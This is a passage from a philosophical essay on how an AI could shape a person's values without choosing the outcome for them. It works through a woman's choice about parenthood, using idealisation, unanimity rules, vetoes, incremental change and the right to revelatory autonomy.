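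The baseline against which influence is measured may be the most important choice. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some purposes, and a human tutor for an AI that teaches. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Suppose Alice would have drifted into unhealthy eating on her own. Measured against no intervention, an assistant that kept her careful would count as influencing her, and one that let her drift would not. Measured against a human dietitian who would have kept her on track, only the assistant that let her drift would count as influencing her.

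## Which procedures avoid choosing the answer in advance?

A designer who sets a baseline or a limit on an AI's influence could defend that choice by arguing that an idealised version of the person would have made it. The designer would then have to defend the idealisation. Carlsmith considers appealing to a standard independent of the person, to the person's actual attitudes, or to the attitudes they would have once idealised, and finds problems with all three.

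### Three ways to justify an idealisation

Full information is the most plausible standard that doesn't depend on the person. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants to make his new puppy happy and doesn't know that it is a robot that feels nothing. As with Fred and his boxes, one fact would correct his mistake. But learning facts doesn't resolve a conflict between a person's values. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, believes that it would be wrong to let a child drown to keep an expensive suit dry, that he may buy a suit even when donating the money could save a child far away, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, but he could know all the facts about both cases and still not know which one.

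Having full information would also require an extraordinary mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrors that bounce light in complex patterns. This being can't explain the appeal to him beyond saying that it's a bit like happiness. If Carlsmith could create either that world or a field of happy puppies, it isn't obvious that he should trust the being and choose the mirrors. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog doesn't ask what the dog would want if it had a galaxy-sized brain, and Carlsmith wonders what makes humans different.

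A designer could instead use whichever idealisation the person favours, but people may have no settled view about how they should reflect, and their answers may depend on the weather or on what they have been reading. Telling them to use the best method doesn't help, because they would still need a way to decide which method is best. People can also be wrong about methods, so endorsing a method isn't enough to make it the right one. For example, someone may endorse a way of balancing principles against intuitions, discover that it would make them give up something they cherish, and reasonably conclude that the method was at fault.

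The remaining possibility is to use the attitudes the person would have after idealisation. This is circular, because the designer has to choose how to idealise the person before asking them, and a bad process can produce attitudes that endorse it. Adding checks doesn't help much. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and ten more copies check each step for another thousand. A hundred copies thinking for a million years might still catch a mistake that the earlier copies missed, so any stopping point seems arbitrary.

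### Could every route lead to the same place?

These problems would be harmless if every reasonable idealisation gave the same answer. Path dependence is one reason to doubt that they would, although Carlsmith accepts that the differences it causes might fade with enough reflection.

The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that fully rational people must converge on the same desires. He holds that people with rational desires can justify them to others. If two people have the same information and reason equally well but want different things, it seems that neither can justify their desire to the other. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) examines this argument.

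Adler replies that this depends on what counts as a justification. One person can explain that they prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values they grew up with, and another can defend modern painting in the same way. Each understands the other's reason without having to change their mind. A mother and a childless woman could have a similar conversation about their lives. Smith could insist on justifications that don't mention a person's own history, but Adler finds nothing in the concept of rationality that clearly requires this.

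People with settled values have something to lose by betting that reflection will converge on one answer. A woman who has devoted twenty years to a cause might abandon it for an outlook that she reached only because of the order in which she read some books. The argument for the bet is that if all routes lead to one answer, people who reflect will find it, and if the routes lead to different answers, none is better than any other and nobody has lost anything. This reasoning may suit people who have few settled values.

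### One woman, five procedures

The woman deciding whether to have a child shows what can happen without convergence. Today she rates parenthood at 4 and childlessness at 6. She would rate them at 9 and 2 if she became a mother, and at 3 and 8 if she remained childless. The table shows the results of applying five procedures to these ratings.

| Procedure | Verdict | Designer's choice that decides it |
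|---|---|---|
| Follow her present values | Childless, 6 to 4 | To consult her before she changes |
| Require her later approval | Both lives pass | Which life to steer her towards |
| Choose the life with the highest later rating | Parent, 9 to 8, but childless, 8 to 7.2, if we multiply the mother's ratings by 0.8 | How to match the two later selves' scales |
| Take a weighted average for each life | Parent if her present self has less than a third of the weight, childless if it has more | The weight |
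| Change course only if every possible self agrees | Childless if she will stay as she is by default, parent if she will adopt unless she withdraws | What counts as the default |

In the last row, if an adoption is about to go ahead, the woman's present self and her childless self both want her to withdraw, but the mother she would become blocks the withdrawal. If no adoption is planned, her present and childless selves block her from starting one.

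The procedure that follows her present values requires no forecast and no common scale, and the values are hers. But she may rate parenthood at 4 because she wrongly believes her parents wouldn't help with a baby, and then the procedure would follow her mistake. The designer could correct this by giving her more information, but would have to decide what to tell her and how much.

### Acting on what survives many routes

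An AI could simulate many routes instead of one, as in the parliament of possible selves, and act only on wants that nearly every version of the woman ends up with. If 980 of 1,000 versions want to stay close to her sister and 530 want a child, the AI could help her stay in touch with her sister and take no side on whether she has a child.

Carlsmith thinks this sort of partial agreement can be informative. He expects that hardly any of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to that would be a mistake, even if those selves disagree about much else.

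The designer still has to choose which routes to simulate, and that choice is as difficult as allocating seats in the parliament. If the AI samples routes by likelihood, and the woman will probably stay childless, a result may look robust only because the AI has simulated few routes in which she becomes a mother.

Varying the order of experiences is a limited test because it can miss an experience that has the same effect whenever it occurs. Suppose an altruist will read the novel that turns its readers into egoists and spend a year working in a hospice. If the first experience fixes their outlook, the two orders will give different results, and the AI will notice. But if the novel permanently converts everyone who reads it, both orders will produce egoists. To discover that the novel is responsible, the AI would have to simulate people who never read it. The designer would then have to decide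 whether those people had avoided a harmful influence or missed an insight.

Simulations can also agree because they share a fault. Wang and colleagues found that language models made different fictional characters change in much the same way after a major life event. If an AI used such a model, 1,000 simulated women might agree because the model couldn't represent how differently real women would respond. Comparing the simulations with real people would help, but that's impossible for changes no one has been through yet.

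### Ranking only what every self agrees on

An AI could report which options it can rank and which it can't, instead of forcing a verdict. Adler develops such a rule, the Unanimity Rule, for theories on which moral facts depend on the preferences of a group of idealised advisers. One option is at least as good as another only if every adviser considers it so. If two advisers prefer different options, neither option is better, and the two aren't equally good. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options but not others.

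Adler's advisers are different people, but we can apply the rule to one woman's possible selves. Suppose she could live near her sister or far away, with or without a child, and all her selves would prefer to live near her sister in either case. The AI could then rank the two lives with a child, and the two without. It couldn't rank any life with a child against any life without one, because the mother and the childless woman would disagree. This would help the woman decide where to live, and show her that learning more about her possible selves wouldn't settle whether to have a child.

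Unanimity may seem too demanding, but majority voting can go round in circles. Suppose that three selves each rank having a child now, having one in five years and never having one:

- The first ranks them now, later, never.
- Another ranks them later, never, now.
- The last ranks them never, now, later.

Two of the three prefer now to later, two prefer later to never, and two prefer never to now. No option is best, because a majority prefers another option to each one. A ranking that places one option above another only when all three agree can leave some pairs unranked, but it can't produce a cycle like this.

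Adler proves a stronger result for cases with at least three options, in which the advisers might have any combination of preferences. The Unanimity Rule is then the only way to produce a consistent ranking, with or without gaps, that meets these conditions:

- If every adviser prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
- If every adviser considers one option at least as good as another, so does the ranking.
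- Every adviser counts equally.
- The ranking of any two options depends only on how the advisers compare those two.

The theorem doesn't show that the woman must use the rule. With only two options, such as parenthood and childlessness, majority voting also meets the conditions. And when the advisers are her possible selves, she could reasonably reject some of the conditions. Adler requires equal treatment because, on the theories in question, the advisers' preferences create the moral facts. If the preferences were only evidence of those facts, some advisers might be better judges than others. The woman may well think that someone who has been a mother is a better judge of motherhood. The last condition ignores how strongly the advisers feel. Adler considers dropping it and using numbers instead, but for the woman that would bring back the problem of putting different selves on one scale.

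Unanimity is also fragile. Suppose that 100 possible selves each have a 99 per cent chance of wanting to live near the sister, and that their preferences are independent. The chance that all of them want to is only 37 per cent:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Adding more selves can create gaps but can't close any. A designer could require only 95 per cent agreement instead of unanimity, but the result would then depend on the threshold and on which selves the AI had counted. The AI would still need a way to handle any gaps it found, whatever the threshold.

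### Letting selves block a change

One answer is to leave things alone unless every self agrees to a change. Another is Yudkowsky's veto rule, which makes it easier for distant selves to prevent something than to bring it about. Both require defining what counts as leaving things alone.

Carroll and colleagues assume that an AI always has an action that counts as doing nothing, but acknowledge that it can be hard to identify in practice. Suppose that an assistant has been reminding the woman to renew her contraceptive prescription. Either continuing the reminders or stopping them might count as doing nothing. If the assistant stops, she may become pregnant. Carroll and colleagues recommend particular caution about influence where inaction is hard to define. They also suggest that if an AI can't do anything that all of a person's selves would welcome, its designers should consider whether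 to build it at all.

A veto also gives power to selves who may not deserve it. Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, might benefit from an accurate article about vaccines. If every self he could become has a veto, the conspiracy theorist can stop the AI from showing Bob the article. The designer could exclude that self, but would first have to decide that his objections don't count.

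### Taking short steps

Large changes are hard to judge in advance, so a person could make a series of small ones, approving each before it happens. The early steps might be uncontroversial. The woman could get some sleep, correct her mistakes about the cost of childcare, and spend a month away from relatives who keep asking about grandchildren. Nearly everyone would trust her judgement more after these steps than before them.

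Carlsmith describes how this trust can fade. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but isn't much cleverer than he is, and he would be inclined to take its advice. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its mind and building a civilisation. He would defer to the ghosts at first, but as they became harder to understand, he would be less confident that their values were good by his standards. Eventually, deciding whether to follow them would be more like creating a value than discovering one.

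A person can accept every step of a change and still end up with an outcome they would have refused at the start. Suppose the woman rates each life by the closeness and independence it offers. Parenthood gets 10 for closeness and 0 for independence, and childlessness gets the reverse. Closeness now counts for 40 per cent of her rating, so parenthood scores 4 and childlessness 6. An AI offers to coach her, and she accepts any month of coaching that would change that weight by at most five percentage points.

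If each month makes her care more about closeness, it will count for 90 per cent of her rating after ten months:

40 + 10 × 5 = 90

She will then rate parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 1. Today she would refuse to make that change all at once. But if each monthly step makes her care less about closeness, she will also accept every step, and after eight months closeness won't matter to her at all. She will rate parenthood at 0 and childlessness at 10. The AI can therefore decide where she ends up by choosing which steps to offer, even though she consents to all of them.

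Checking in with her along the way may not help, because the AI would be asking someone it had already changed. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining an AI on a person's latest preferences. If the AI has already entrenched an outlook in that person, they may confirm that they want to keep it.

The woman could protect herself by setting a limit for the whole process, for example that closeness should never count for more than 55 per cent. This would stop her from drifting much further than she intended, but it might also stop her from learning something. A man who despises immigrants might limit how much he was willing to like them, and so never discover that he had been wrong. No fixed limit will prevent every loss and still allow every discovery, and the woman may not know enough before she changes to choose a good one.

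### Keeping options open

If the woman's selves disagree, an AI could help keep both lives available. It could help her save money, look after her health and find out how long she can wait before having a child becomes difficult. This is useful if she expects to learn something in the meantime.

The AI would have to decide which options mattered most, because it couldn't keep them all open. A job abroad might create new opportunities but make it harder to adopt at home. Some ways of life also require giving up other options. A couple who always keep open the possibility of separating may never have the marriage they wanted. And the woman can't wait forever to decide whether to have a child.

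### Leaving the choice to the person

The AI could let the woman decide. Akhlaghi (2022) argues in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* that people have a right to make such decisions themselves. In one example, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent and his brother Charlie is considering trying to stop him. Akhlaghi argues that Charlie can't know in advance whether parenthood would be bad for Adam or whether staying childless would have higher expected utility, so he can't use either reason to justify interfering. Even if Charlie felt joy and unconditional love when he held his own baby, Adam might feel fear and resentment. It is also unclear whether Charlie should consider Adam's current interests or those he would have as a parent.

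Akhlaghi proposes a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for oneself whether to discover who one will become. It rests on the value of helping to make oneself the person one is. Other people have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs the right, as when someone wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like. The right is stronger for choices that are more likely to change someone's core values, so it takes a much better reason to interfere with going to university than with eating a first cheeseburger.

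Interference includes rational persuasion as well as force and manipulation. Charlie could give Adam good arguments and still violate his right by pressing them too forcefully, or before Adam has had a chance to think for himself. Charlie could also violate it by talking as if he knew what parenthood would be like for Adam. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi accepts that some advice, such as factual information, is permissible when a person asks for it.

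If the woman asks, an AI could tell her that 60 per cent of similar women rated parenthood at 8 or more. That is a fact about other people, not a claim to know what her own life would be like. But the AI would probably violate her right by raising the subject every evening or telling her that she would love being a mother.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree with Akhlaghi that people are justified in interfering with transformative choices much less often than they think. But they reject the new right, arguing that it can't apply to many transformative choices and that, on its most plausible reading, it would also protect many choices unlikely to transform anyone. They also argue that Akhlaghi's account relies on knowledge that nobody has, no less than the rejected ones do. This criticism seems at least partly correct. If the right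 is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's values, Charlie has to predict how much parenthood would change Adam before he can know how good a reason he needs for interfering.

In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds a right to decline transformative experiences. In one example, seventeen-year-old Samuel could skip his last year of school and go straight to university. Silver thinks his parents would wrong him by forcing him to go, even if it would make him happier, because people have helped to make themselves who they are and are entitled to affirm the result. An AI that respected both rights wouldn't push the woman towards parenthood or away from it. But she can't use Silver's right to avoid changing, because staying childless would change her too.

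Leaving the choice to the woman avoids comparing her possible selves, but it gives authority to her present self. There are good reasons for this. She is the one who exists and has to act, and, as Pettigrew notes in discussing nudges, some people would rather make their own mistakes than have someone steer them towards a better choice. But the approach requires someone who can choose. Mrs Black's family can't hand the decision about antibiotics back to her if she no longer understands it.

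The designer may also influence a choice that appears to be the woman's own. If she is undecided, her choice may depend on whether she hears first about happy mothers or tired ones. The AI could present the same facts in different orders and in different ways to see whether her answer changes, and it should tell her if it does. Someone still has to decide which facts to include, although she can ask for others.

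### Some assumptions are better than others

Each of these procedures relies on at least one assumption that doesn't come from facts about the woman, but that doesn't make them all equally arbitrary. Carlsmith points out that people who can't agree on a voting system may still all reject one that would make everybody lose horribly. Similarly, some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest.

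An AI might assume that the woman should base her decision on true beliefs about childcare. She would almost certainly agree, and so would the mother and the childless woman she might become. The AI might also assume that her present self should have a weight of 0.3 and not 0.35. It is hard to think of any reason to prefer one of these weights to the other, but parenthood wins by 7.5 to 7.4 with a weight of 0.3, and childlessness wins by 7.3 to 7.25 with a weight of 0.35.

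An assumption is less troubling if any reasonable alternative would give the same verdict, or if the person accepts it once they understand what depends on it. So an AI has good grounds to help the woman stay close to her sister, because nearly all her selves want this whichever routes it simulates. It has poor grounds to choose parenthood for her by setting a weight she didn't choose herself. It also matters how easily she could recover from a mistake, since she could move back if she regretted leaving her sister's town but couldn't undo having a child.

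These comparisons also require judgement, since people can disagree about which alternatives are reasonable. But if all procedures were equally arbitrary, one that made the woman spend her life eating bricks would be no worse than one that gave her accurate information and let her decide.

Carlsmith thinks that people eventually have to choose their values instead of continuing to ask what an idealised self would want. He had a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, even if every reasonable idealisation would produce it. The woman is likewise free to reject either the mother or the childless woman she might become. An AI could describe both to her, but if it chose between them without being asked, its designers would be making a choice that Carlsmith thinks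 is hers.
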